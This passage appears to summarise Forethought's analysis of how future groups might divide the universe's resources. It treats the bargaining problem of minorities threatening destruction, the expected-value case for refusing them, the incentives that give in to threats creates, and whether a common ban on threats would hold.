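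If the majority only wants to keep as much as it can, it should refuse when it thinks the chance that the minority will carry out its threat is below about 49%, because refusing would then leave it with more than half on average (0.99 × 0.51 ≈ 0.505). It also has to consider that giving in could encourage others to make the same demand. If a second group of 1% did so and the majority gave in to both, nobody else would have anything left.

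Most groups that made this threat would probably be bluffing, because they would lose their own share by carrying it out. C might not be, since it values an empty universe at 0 and the division at −1.40, and so would gain by its own values from destroying everything. C's members may think that killing everyone is wrong even when it leads to an outcome they value more, but A and B would be relying on that. If that assumption were mistaken, A could lose 0.60, which gives it a selfish reason to want the arenas closed. However, if groups could get concessions by preferring an empty universe to a bad compromise, more of them would claim that preference, and some might bring up their children to have it.

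Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage, because a terrible use of 1% of the universe can outweigh a good use of all the rest. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. It also worries that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

A ban on threats would be another common floor, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would agree to one or that it would last. A group that cares only about its own domain has little reason to fear threats to hurt animals elsewhere, so it may not want to contribute to enforcement. The ban also wouldn't help C if B sincerely loves its arenas, because B wouldn't be building them to threaten anyone.
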